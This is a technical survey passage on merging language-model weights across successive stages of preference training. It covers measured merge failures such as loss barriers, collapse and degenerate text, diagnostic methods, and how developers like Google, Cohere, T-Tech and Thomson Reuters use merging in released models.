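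The gap to joint training depended heavily on the benchmark. The table gives final accuracy after 20 tasks. Neither merging method was allowed to keep past models. The Stanford Cars benchmark requires telling similar cars apart.

| Benchmark | Pre-trained model | MagMax | Wang and Deng | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 72.2 | 79.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 78.6 | 89.4 |
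| Stanford Cars | 64.4 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 84.4 |

Wang and Deng's method achieved 73% of joint training's improvement over the pre-trained model on ImageNet-R, 52% on CIFAR-100 and 13% on Stanford Cars. It scored 73.2 on Stanford Cars with five tasks instead of 20, so the poor result with 20 tasks is partly due to the number of merges. Preferences may resemble Stanford Cars more than the other benchmarks because they can also depend on small differences, such as a single warning in an answer about a dose.

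### Rivals that train on a stream of preferences

*LifeAlign* uses a sequence of six preference datasets, which comes closest to the problem a developer faces. The method changes the preference loss to protect what the model already does well. It also compresses what the model learned at each stage and adds it to a long-term memory. This second step is related to merging because it combines what different stages taught, but it is not a weighted average of an old and a new model, so the results do not show how a plain average would do on the same datasets.

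Iterated RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 form of joint retraining, reuses the old comparisons but trains a fresh model each round, without averaging weights. If the rounds are equally large, each supplies 1/t of the comparisons after t rounds, the same share that the λ = 1/t rule gives each parallel model. The fresh model can also find solutions that lie off the line between any two earlier models. In Sokar and colleagues' test, this added more than 20 points.

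A model trained on accumulated data is slow to adapt when annotators change their minds. Suppose all rounds are the same size and the guidelines on dose questions change at the eighth. The first seven rounds of labels favour refusing, so by the earlier formula for pooled labels, the model keeps preferring refusal until the fifteenth round, when the new labels outnumber the old ones. The developer can shorten this delay by deleting or down-weighting the old dose comparisons while keeping the ones about wifi, whereas a single λ cannot treat the two topics differently.

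## Measured failures of merging

Language models fine-tuned from the same weights can land in separate low-loss regions. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues linked these regions to different ways of solving the task. They studied many copies of BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting values of their final layer.

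### Barriers between models with a shared start

One of their tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The nurse called the patient" implies "The patient was called by the nurse", but not "The nurse was called by the patient". Some copies of BERT had learned to check only whether the two sentences share the same words, while others used the grammar. The two kinds score almost the same on ordinary test questions, so the researchers ranked the copies on a diagnostic set of misleading pairs and took the five best and the five worst.

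Averaging two copies that used the same strategy worked well. When the copies used different strategies, the loss on ordinary test questions rose to a barrier at weights between theirs, and accuracy fell. Copies trained to recognise duplicate questions formed similar clusters.

The researchers measured the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier between any two points on the line, including points between the parents. It is at least as large as the barrier between the parents, so it can reveal a local bump that comparing with the parents alone would understate. More training did not reliably close the gap. Copies near the edge of a cluster sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre moved further in.

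In the medical example, one training run on the dose comparisons might learn to give a careful answer whenever the user names a drug, while another might learn to weigh how dangerous the amount is. Both would pass an ordinary test on dose questions, but their average could fail it. If that happens, the developer could retrain the new parent with a different random seed and see whether the second version connects to the old model.

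Results on newer language models are mixed. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared adapters trained on reasoning problems by several methods. Loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93 when interpolating from the weights of a supervised adapter to those of one trained by reinforcement learning on stored answers. When interpolating from another adapter to one trained with DPO, loss rose sharply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64, which the researchers call a barrier.

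The researchers measured the loss on the bare final answer placed directly after the question. The DPO model reasons at length before answering, and its correct solutions to competition problems had a median of 5,100 characters, against 1,100 for the supervised model. It would therefore give a bare answer a low probability even on problems it can solve. The researchers acknowledge this but still believe that averaging destroyed the solution. Their comparison of internal activity partly supports this view. The DPO model's similarity to two of the other models was about 0.93 in the early layers and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onward.

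*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no barrier between a language model trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. After every stage of a sequence of tasks, accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the two models' weights, and the averages often matched or beat both parents. The researchers tested only three points between the parents, which would reveal a wide barrier but could miss a narrow one.

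### Collapse when the parents are far apart

The largest losses come from merging specialist models trained for a long time on different material. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges of models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. Seven merges collapsed, meaning they scored more than 10 points below the pre-trained base model or could no longer predict ordinary text. The other 15 scored at most a point below the base.

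The researchers looked for a warning sign that a developer could compute before merging. At each weight, they take the variance of the parents' task vectors, which they call interference. For two parents this is the square of half the difference between their changes. With c as the fraction of the average change that the merge applies, K as the number of parents and I as the mean interference, the score is

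score = c × √(I / K)

With two parents, the score is therefore proportional to the typical distance between their weights after their task vectors are rescaled to equal length. The quadratic analysis also predicts trouble as this distance grows. The researchers set the danger threshold at 1.9 in the units of the table.

| Models merged | Score (thousandths) | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
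| Qwen2.5 7B: mathematics and code | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: mathematics and finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: code model and its instruction-trained version | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: Tulu 3 and its DPO-trained version | 0.002 | 59.3 | 64.5 |

Five of the seven collapsed merges exceeded the threshold, and none of the harmless ones did. The researchers also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before running them and got 12 right. The two they got wrong are in the second and third rows of the table.

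The merging procedure matters for interpreting the poor result in the third row, where an old model was merged with its own successor. Lee and colleagues add only half of the average change to the base model, and by default they leave the attention layers at their base values. Their merged model is therefore partway back to the general Qwen model, not on the line between the two code models. Under the same procedure, Tulu 3 and its DPO version merged without harm. This suggests that one stage of preference training moves the weights very little, though the benchmarks do not measure whether the preferences survived.

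The procedure does not explain every collapse. An ordinary spherical average of the mathematics and code models, without these adjustments, scored only 30.0.

Further training can improve two models but make their merge worse. Researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the two merged safely. The researchers then trained both on another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each model became better at predicting text in its own domain, but the average of their weights scored 20.3 points below the base model.

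Lee and colleagues' repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then shrinks the result, layer by layer, by an amount that depends on the interference. With PRISM, all five merges that had been above the threshold scored within half a point of the base model, but the change to the base weights was only 2.2% as large as the plain average's. Shrinking the plain average uniformly to the same size worked about as well on the six benchmarks (68.1 against 67.8), though PRISM did better on code. On hard mathematics problems, the repaired model scored 30.2 and the mathematics specialist 53.6. PRISM avoids collapse mainly by moving the merged model back to the base, so it is little use to a developer who wants to keep what both parents learned.

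Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight models at a time, each trained on a different text-classification task. Plain weight averaging lost an average of 14% to 29% of the single-task models' accuracy, depending on the base model. The losses varied much more between tasks than between merging methods. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% at judging the sentiment of a review, but from 78.9% to 19.7% at identifying what a pronoun refers to.

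They found that the angle between task vectors and the share of weights with opposite signs barely predicted these losses. Differences between the models' internal activity on the same inputs predicted them much better. Lee and colleagues also found sign disagreement misleading, and their successful score uses the absolute size of the disagreement instead. Cao and colleagues start their explanation from the distance Δ between the internal representations that different tasks need. A representation between two that are Δ apart is at least Δ/2 from one of them, whichever merging method produced it. They prove a lower bound on the error that grows with Δ².

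*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that adding task vectors was the only merging method that reliably improved on the base model when the parent models came from varied sources. More elaborate methods designed to reduce interference usually brought no notable improvement.

### Broken text behind good scores

Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found that merging could cause text degeneration in particular places, even when overall benchmark performance seemed to improve. They tested 16 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with three merging methods: adding task vectors, TIES, and a combination of DARE and TIES. To steer the models towards different human preferences, they both averaged parent models and extrapolated past one of them.

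In an example from *LED-Merging* (2025), an average of a general Llama 3 model, a mathematics model and a code model produced the right answer to a problem, "2 weeks", and then printed it over and over. An automatic checker that looks for the right number would mark this output as correct.

Extrapolation degrades performance when λ goes too far. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) treats a DPO-trained model as the average of its supervised predecessor and an unknown, better model, so moving past the DPO model, to λ above 1, should lead towards the better one. In tests of writing style, *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) found that extrapolation worked until λ reached about 2, or −1 in the other direction, after which performance degraded. Hu and colleagues' Gemma model had already lost much of its ability to follow instructions at λ =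 1.5.

Extrapolation also enlarges accidental changes. In the margin example from the first section, medical training lowered the margin for refusing the wifi request from 1.5 to −0.3. If the margin keeps changing at the same rate, λ = 1.5 lowers it to −1.2, so the extrapolated model helps with the wifi request more readily than the new model does.

Errors from merging affect models that write text more than models that classify it, because each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. According to *DARTS* (2026), the difference between a merged model's internal activity and its parent's depends on the position in the text. If a merged model had a 0.1% chance of falling into a loop at each token, it would spoil 1.6% of 16-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers. *Rewarded soups* tested many of its successful merges on answers of 16 to 32 tokens, which would rarely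 show such loops. Accuracy on preference comparisons would never show them, because the model only scores existing answers.

A developer should have the merged model write long answers, count how many repeat phrases or hit the length limit, and read some of the worst.

### Geometry conflict

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, tried to predict which stage of training will damage earlier ones. They look at the matrix Δ of changes that a stage made to one layer and compute C = ΔᵀΔ, which records the input directions to which the layer's response changed, and by how much. For two such matrices A and B, the conflict is

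conflict = [ tr A + tr B − 2 tr( (A^½ B A^½)^½ ) ] / (tr A + tr B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is 0 if the two stages changed the same directions by the same amounts and 1 if they changed entirely different directions. Suppose a layer has one input direction for medicine and one for wifi. If the old stage changed the layer's response to them by 1 and 3, and the new stage by 3 and 1, the conflict is (10 + 10 − 12) / 20 = 0.4.

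The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sequences of tasks and measured how far the score on each old task fell below its previous best. They then ranked the training steps by this drop and by each candidate warning sign, and computed the correlation between the rankings. The correlation was 0.30 for the conflict between pairs of stages, 0.48 for the size of the update, and 0.59 for a comparison of the stages' changes with everything the model had accumulated so far.

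That correlation rose from 0.16 for the smallest model to 0.86 for the largest. It was 0.70 when training used only new data, and weaker when training included replay or merging. A developer who already merges after every stage would therefore get less warning from it.

The merging method builds two merges, a plain one and a corrected one that rescales the stages' changes to a shared geometry before combining them. It then blends the two layer by layer, using more of the corrected merge in layers with more conflict. The table gives accuracy on questions in 14 subjects after training on the subjects one at a time.

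| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| Replay of old data | 59.6 | 66.5 |
| Best earlier merging method | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Conflict-controlled merging | 63.7 | 67.8 |
| Joint training | 65.3 | 68.6 |

The method closed 84% of the gap between new-data training and joint training on the smaller model and 90% on the larger. Most of that improvement comes from merging in general, since the best earlier method scored only about a point lower. When the researchers removed either the conflict control or the shared geometry, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points. They ran that test on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, where the conflict measure tracked forgetting least closely, so conflict control may help more in larger models.

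The measure cannot detect a reversal. If a new stage exactly undoes the old stage's changes, Δ becomes −Δ and ΔᵀΔ stays the same, so new annotators who reversed the old preference on dose questions could produce a measured conflict of zero. Wang and colleagues also measured the cosine between the stages' gradients, which distinguishes opposite directions but tracked forgetting less well.

### Interference between low-rank adapters

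Developers often train preferences into low-rank adapters, which store the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Many pairs of thin matrices give the same product. For example, if B and A are single numbers, B = 1 and A = 1 make the same change as B = −1 and A = −1. Averaging B and A separately gives 0 for both, which erases the change that both adapters make. Permutation symmetry causes a similar problem when averaging whole networks.

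Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, ran one of the few tests that merge models trained on different preference datasets. Each dataset paired answers from two small models in the same family and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. They trained a separate adapter on each dataset for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using DPO for reasoning and a related method for questions that require searching for information.

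The merging method breaks each adapter's change into input directions, output directions and strengths. It rotates each adapter's directions to match a reference adapter's as closely as possible, averages the three parts separately and multiplies the averages together.

| Method | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single dataset | 77.2 | 53.7 |
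| Two datasets in sequence | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| All datasets together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Plain average of adapters | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| TIES | 77.7 | 57.4 |
| Aligned average | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Training in sequence left the model worse than before any preference training, and even joint training did worse than training on the best single dataset. Plain averaging scored 0.7 points lower than training on the best single dataset on reasoning but much higher on search. Alignment added 2.8 points on reasoning and 1.1 on search.

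Alignment does not fully explain this gain. The researchers' method needs alignment because it averages the adapters' two matrices separately. The plain average it beats multiplies out each adapter's matrices before averaging, so the arbitrary choice of matrices cannot affect it. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) tries to prevent interference earlier by keeping the adapters in directions at right angles to one another, which helps only if the developer plans for merging before training.

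Sun and colleagues also measured specific behaviours. The original model checked its information in 57.2% of search tasks. After training on one dataset, it checked in only 5.3% of tasks but adapted its searches in 88.9%. After training on the other dataset instead, it checked in 75.9% and adapted in 14.7%. A merge of the two trained models checked in 61.2% and adapted in 56.7%, both above the average of the two. Compared with the first trained model, the merge restored checking but adapted its searches about a third less often.

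### Telling three causes apart

A merge may perform poorly because a loss barrier separates the models, because averaging weakened an old preference even without a barrier, or because the combined preferences contradict each other. The table gives invented accuracies for the medical update from the first section, with end points that match the old and updated models there.

| Held-out comparisons | λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
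|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics (agreed), smooth line | 75 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Antibiotics (agreed), barrier | 75 | 62 | 51 | 63 | 77 |
| Wifi (old-only), diluted | 75 | 74 | 71 | 66 | 60 |
| Doses (contradicted), old labels | 75 | 67 | 48 | 32 | 25 |
| Doses (contradicted), new labels | 25 | 33 | 52 | 68 | 75 |

When there is a barrier, the old-stage and new-stage accuracy curves, plotted against λ, both fall below the straight lines between their end points. In this example, if the barrier affects only the antibiotics comparisons, an equal merge scores 62.7% on the old stage and 51.6% on the new one, which is 5.6 and 8.8 points below those lines.

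The clearest check for a merged reward model is to test it on comparisons that both parents get right. Averaging the parents' scores would keep these right at every λ, so any that the merged model gets wrong are errors caused by averaging the weights. For policies, the developer also needs to read long answers.

No repair in these studies both removes a barrier between parents with a shared starting point and keeps what each parent learned. Reordering units did not help in Juneja and colleagues' experiments, and PRISM loses most of the learning. Lee and colleagues' experiment with the Japanese and biomedical models suggests that training the new parent for fewer steps or at a lower learning rate might help, by keeping the two parents from moving too far apart.

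In **dilution**, the old-stage curve falls smoothly as λ rises and can stay above the straight line between its endpoints throughout. At λ = 0.5, the wifi comparisons score 71% against a floor of 67.5%, which meets the connectivity condition but is still 4 points below the old model. The overall curve can hide this drop if the agreed comparisons improve, so the developer should plot the old-only comparisons separately. The average margin between the preferred and rejected answers is more sensitive than accuracy, because it shrinks before any ranking flips.

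Comparing the merged model with an ensemble, as described earlier for reward models, shows whether averaging the weights caused the merged model to lose the wifi preference. If the ensemble loses it too, λ is too high.

Dilution has the most remedies. Training the new parent in sequence, adding a task vector at full strength, and setting a separate λ for each group of layers all helped in the experiments described earlier, though mostly with general skills rather than preferences. Sun and colleagues found that aligning adapters raised scores. *AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far a merge can move an aligned model in the directions that most affect its aligned behaviour, though its developers caution that it is not a universal safety fix.

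The two curves for the dose questions mirror each other at every λ, however smooth the line is, which suggests that the old and new preferences contradict each other. To confirm this, the developer can have annotators relabel a sample of the old comparisons under the new guidelines and look for answers they now reject.

When two rewards conflict only in part, retraining may find a better compromise than merging, as it did for the more strongly opposed rewards in *Rewarded soups*. When the same prompt and answers carry opposite labels, no choice of λ can satisfy both, so the developer has to resolve the conflict. If the new guidelines replace the old ones, the developer should remove the old dose comparisons from both the training data and the retention test. If both preferences are valid for different people, the prompt has to distinguish the cases, as in the earlier nurse example.

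## What developers report about merging in released models

Several developers of widely used language models average weights before release. Their technical reports describe what they use merging for, but are weaker evidence of how well it works, because developers rarely train a second model without the merge or publish their models' accuracy on preference comparisons from an earlier round.

### Averages of similar runs

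*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes merging in one sentence, without coefficients or results. Meta averaged models from experiments with different versions of the data or different hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) at the reward modelling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO stages. Meta may therefore have averaged reward models trained on different versions of a preference dataset, which the published experiments on reward models have not tried. But versions of one dataset usually share most of their comparisons, so these models probably differed much less than models trained under different guidelines.

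*Gemma 2* (2024) describes two kinds of averaging. Google's developers averaged models from pipeline runs with different hyperparameters, and they also "average the models obtained after each phase", where the phases are supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. This could mean that they averaged the supervised model with the RLHF model, which would make Gemma 2 a released example of averaging a model with its own earlier version. It could also mean that they averaged several runs at the end of each phase. They tested the effects of distillation (training on a larger model's predictions), architecture and prompt formatting separately, but did not separately test the effect of merging.

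Google trained Gemma 3 with reinforcement learning that used improved versions of WARM and WARP, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The reward combined scores from averaged reward models trained on human feedback with the results of running the model's code and checking its answers to mathematics problems. This is the clearest case of merged reward models in a released assistant. Google does not state how many reward models it averaged, in what proportions, or how it improved the methods.

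The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, while its predecessor scored 1220. Google had also changed the architecture, the pre-training data and much of the post-training, so the scores don't show how much merging contributed. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, plus a mode in which the model reasons before answering, so Google may still be merging models.

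*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) compares several methods of merging checkpoints from a single preference-training run of Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. On Polish benchmarks, an equal average of three models from different phases of the run consistently did best. This agrees with Hitit and colleagues' finding that elaborate merging methods seldom beat simple ones. But because all three models came from the same run, there were no older guidelines for the merged model to retain.

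Averaging checkpoints from late in pre-training, before any preference training, has given mixed results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging the last six checkpoints, saved 25 training steps apart, with later ones weighted more heavily, consistently produced a stronger model than any single checkpoint in that window. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of the 22 merged checkpoints tested was uniformly better than the best single checkpoint, and the developers kept the single one.

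The difference may be due to how far apart the checkpoints are. The six A.X K2 checkpoints span 125 steps, while one of the German-English merging windows spans 60,000. Developers have little reason to write about merges they discarded, so published reports probably make merging look more reliable than it is.

### Merging specialists

Some developers train a separate model for each skill and merge them at the end. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere did this for its business assistant. Its researchers used ordinary weighted averages and chose each model's share by manual search. Raising a specialist model's share usually improved performance in its own field, but the losses in other fields were much less predictable. So they raised the share of any specialist whose field was lagging and tried small changes to the best merge so far.

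Cohere also tried spherical interpolation and task vectors and found no significant improvement over ordinary averaging. Ordinary averaging is also easier to track when a pipeline includes several merges, because an average of averages is still an average of the original models, and a developer can work out each model's exact share. Repeated spherical interpolation does not reduce to a single average in this way, and its result depends on the order of merging.

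Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, measured how much the order matters. They work at T-Tech, a Russian technology company that wanted one model to serve more than 200 internal applications. They gave Qwen3-32B one round of supervised training, then made three copies and trained each by reinforcement learning on a different reward. The rewards covered general helpfulness, following instructions, and function calling, in which the model writes a correctly formatted request to another program. They then merged two of the copies by spherical interpolation and merged the result with the third.

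Merging the instruction and function-calling specialists first, then adding the general one, worked best. The other two orders scored 3 to 4 points lower on the company's own tasks. With the best order, the choice of checkpoints typically changed scores by less than a point. The order can also change each parent's share of the merged model, as it does when a developer merges after every stage.

Unlike most developers, T-Tech also trained single models on all three rewards together. Higher is better in every column of the table, and the last row is calculated from the others.

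| Model | Russian chat | Company tasks | Instructions | Function calling, Russian | Function calling, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supervised model | 92.5 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 58.2 | 68.6 |
| Specialist for that column | 95.3 | 70.7 | 82.7 | 66.7 | 72.3 |
| Merge of the three specialists | 93.9 | 69.6 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Joint training | 94.0 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 60.9 | 70.4 |
| Joint training from the general specialist, 1.7 times the budget | 94.7 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 72.1 |
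| Share of the specialist's gain that the merge kept | 51% | 75% | 30% | 91% | 100% |

Joint training from the shared model did slightly better than the merge on chat and company tasks, but much worse on Russian function calling. Joint training from the general specialist, with more compute, matched the merge overall. The figure of 1.7 is hard to interpret as a saving, because the merge needed three reinforcement learning runs. A clearer benefit of merging is that T-Tech can add a skill by training one more specialist and searching for new coefficients, instead of searching again for a workable balance of rewards.

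The merge kept almost all of the function-calling gain but only 30% of the gain in following instructions. Conflict between the specialists may explain part of this. The general specialist scored 77.3 on following instructions, lower than the model it started from, so including it probably lowered the merged model's score. This fits the experiments in *Rewarded soups*, where merging did worse when rewards conflicted.

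T-Tech also tried retraining a reward model on a general set of preference pairs combined with the company's own. The resulting policy scored 68.6 on company tasks, down from 70.7 with the general reward model, and its average answer grew from 286 tokens to 362. The researchers suspect that the retrained reward model had picked up superficial features of style. They kept the general reward model and did not try merging it with one trained on company data, so the test does not show whether merging avoids this problem with pooling preference data.

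*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes merging two specialist models, Marathon and Sprint, into one 35-billion-parameter model. An equal average of the two beat both parents on two benchmarks of automated work, scored between them on a third, and fell modestly below the better parent on a fourth. The developers describe merging as a way to balance capabilities rather than a uniform improvement. Before averaging, they had to convert the two checkpoints to a common layout, because checkpoints can store equivalent weights in different arrangements. Averaging mismatched arrangements would damage the model, much as averaging networks with differently ordered units does.

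### Merging back towards an earlier model

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, give a much fuller account of merging with an earlier checkpoint. They built the Thomson models for Thomson Reuters, for work in law, tax and journalism. They started from open Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, that had already been through supervised and preference training. Their pipeline has three steps:

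1. **Changing the model's values.** The researchers edited the weights and then trained with DPO to change the model's answers on contested political, historical and social topics. Experts wrote or corrected some of the preferred answers, following a public set of principles.
2. **Adding knowledge.** They trained the model to predict the text of 200 billion tokens of documents, then merged it with the model from just before this training.
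3. **Training for tasks.** They used DPO and then reinforcement learning to teach the model to apply the new knowledge.

The documents in the second step were roughly one-third the company's own material, one-third synthetic rewritings of that material, and one-third general text, code and mathematics to rehearse existing skills. Even so, this training eroded what the model had learned from its earlier post-training. The merge is the usual linear one, with the model from before the document training as the old parent.

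The researchers first tried gentler training on the same mixture, using low-rank adapters, lower learning rates or shorter schedules. Each protected general skills but weakened specialist learning to a similar extent. After the third step, none of these models did better on either general or specialist tests than one that had skipped the document training. More post-training on general data could also have restored lost skills, but it takes more compute the more a model has forgotten.

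They then tested how the strength of training affects the merge. They varied the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.00002 and the training length from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and merged the resulting models at ratios from 1:9 to 10:0 (λ from 0.1 to 1). Every merged model received the same amount of post-training before the final tests. They multiplied the learning rate by the number of tokens as a rough index of how far training moved the weights. This index covers a hundredfold range.

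Strong training followed by merging with a small λ consistently gave better results on both general and specialist tests than weaker training. With strong enough training, the merged model also beat a model that had skipped the document training. The best trade-offs all came from merged models with strong training. The researchers report average standardised scores, which rank the combinations but don't show how many points of accuracy separate them. In describing the merging step, they don't give the coefficient for the released models.

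### How this compares with the experiments

The advantage of strong training followed by merging matches the alignment tax and WARP experiments, where it also beat stopping early.

Merging's advantage over a shorter training run does not follow from the quadratic analysis. If both rewards are equally steep in every direction, gradient descent moves in a straight line, so stopping early and merging reach the same models. In the two-weight example with unequal steepness, stopping early did better than merging. A plausible reason merging can still do better in practice is that a short run never learns some of the specialist knowledge, so a small share of a long run contains more of it than a whole short run does. The Thomson experiments don't test this explanation.

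The results also seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which training a Japanese and a biomedical model for longer made their merge much worse. Both of those parents had moved away from their base model, in different directions. In Thomson only one parent moved, and a third of its training data was for rehearsing general skills. Thomson's merged models also went through more training before the tests, which could have repaired damage that Lee and colleagues would have counted as a collapse.

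Chen and colleagues' preference for a small λ is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 followed instructions less well as the instruction-trained parent's share fell. In Thomson, the old parent is the one that follows instructions well, so it needs a large share.

A different ratio worked best for Soro, a Tajik model built on Gemma 3. Its developers merged their instruction-trained model with Google's instruction-trained version, and *Soro* (2026) reports that about 80% Soro and 20% Gemma was best for both model sizes. They had trained only low-rank adapters, on 1.9 billion tokens of text followed by 40,000 instruction examples. That is far lighter training than Thomson's, so Soro's weights probably changed less and could make up a larger share of the merge. Copying a published λ is therefore risky unless the amount of training is similar.

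### Whether the earlier preferences survived

Of the released models, Thomson comes closest to a test of retention, because its first step taught preferences and its second step could have erased them. The researchers published scores for the original Qwen model, the model after the change of values, and the final model.

| Test | Original Qwen | After the change of values | Final Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
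| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Political neutrality, which the first step had raised by almost 34 points, rose further by the end. However, the later reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that followed the public principles, so it could have restored neutrality even if the document training had damaged it and the merge had not repaired it. The researchers did not publish the merged model's scores from before its final training, which would have separated the effect of the merge from that of the reinforcement learning.

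The change of values lowered the adversarial testing score by 17 points, and the final model regained most of them. The merge cannot explain this recovery, because it moved the weights back towards the model that already had the lower score, not towards the original Qwen. The preference training after the merge is a more likely cause, because its data, chosen to strengthen abilities weakened in the first two steps, included safety examples. To restore a preference by merging, a developer needs a checkpoint from before the preference weakened, and the checkpoint just before the latest training may be too late.
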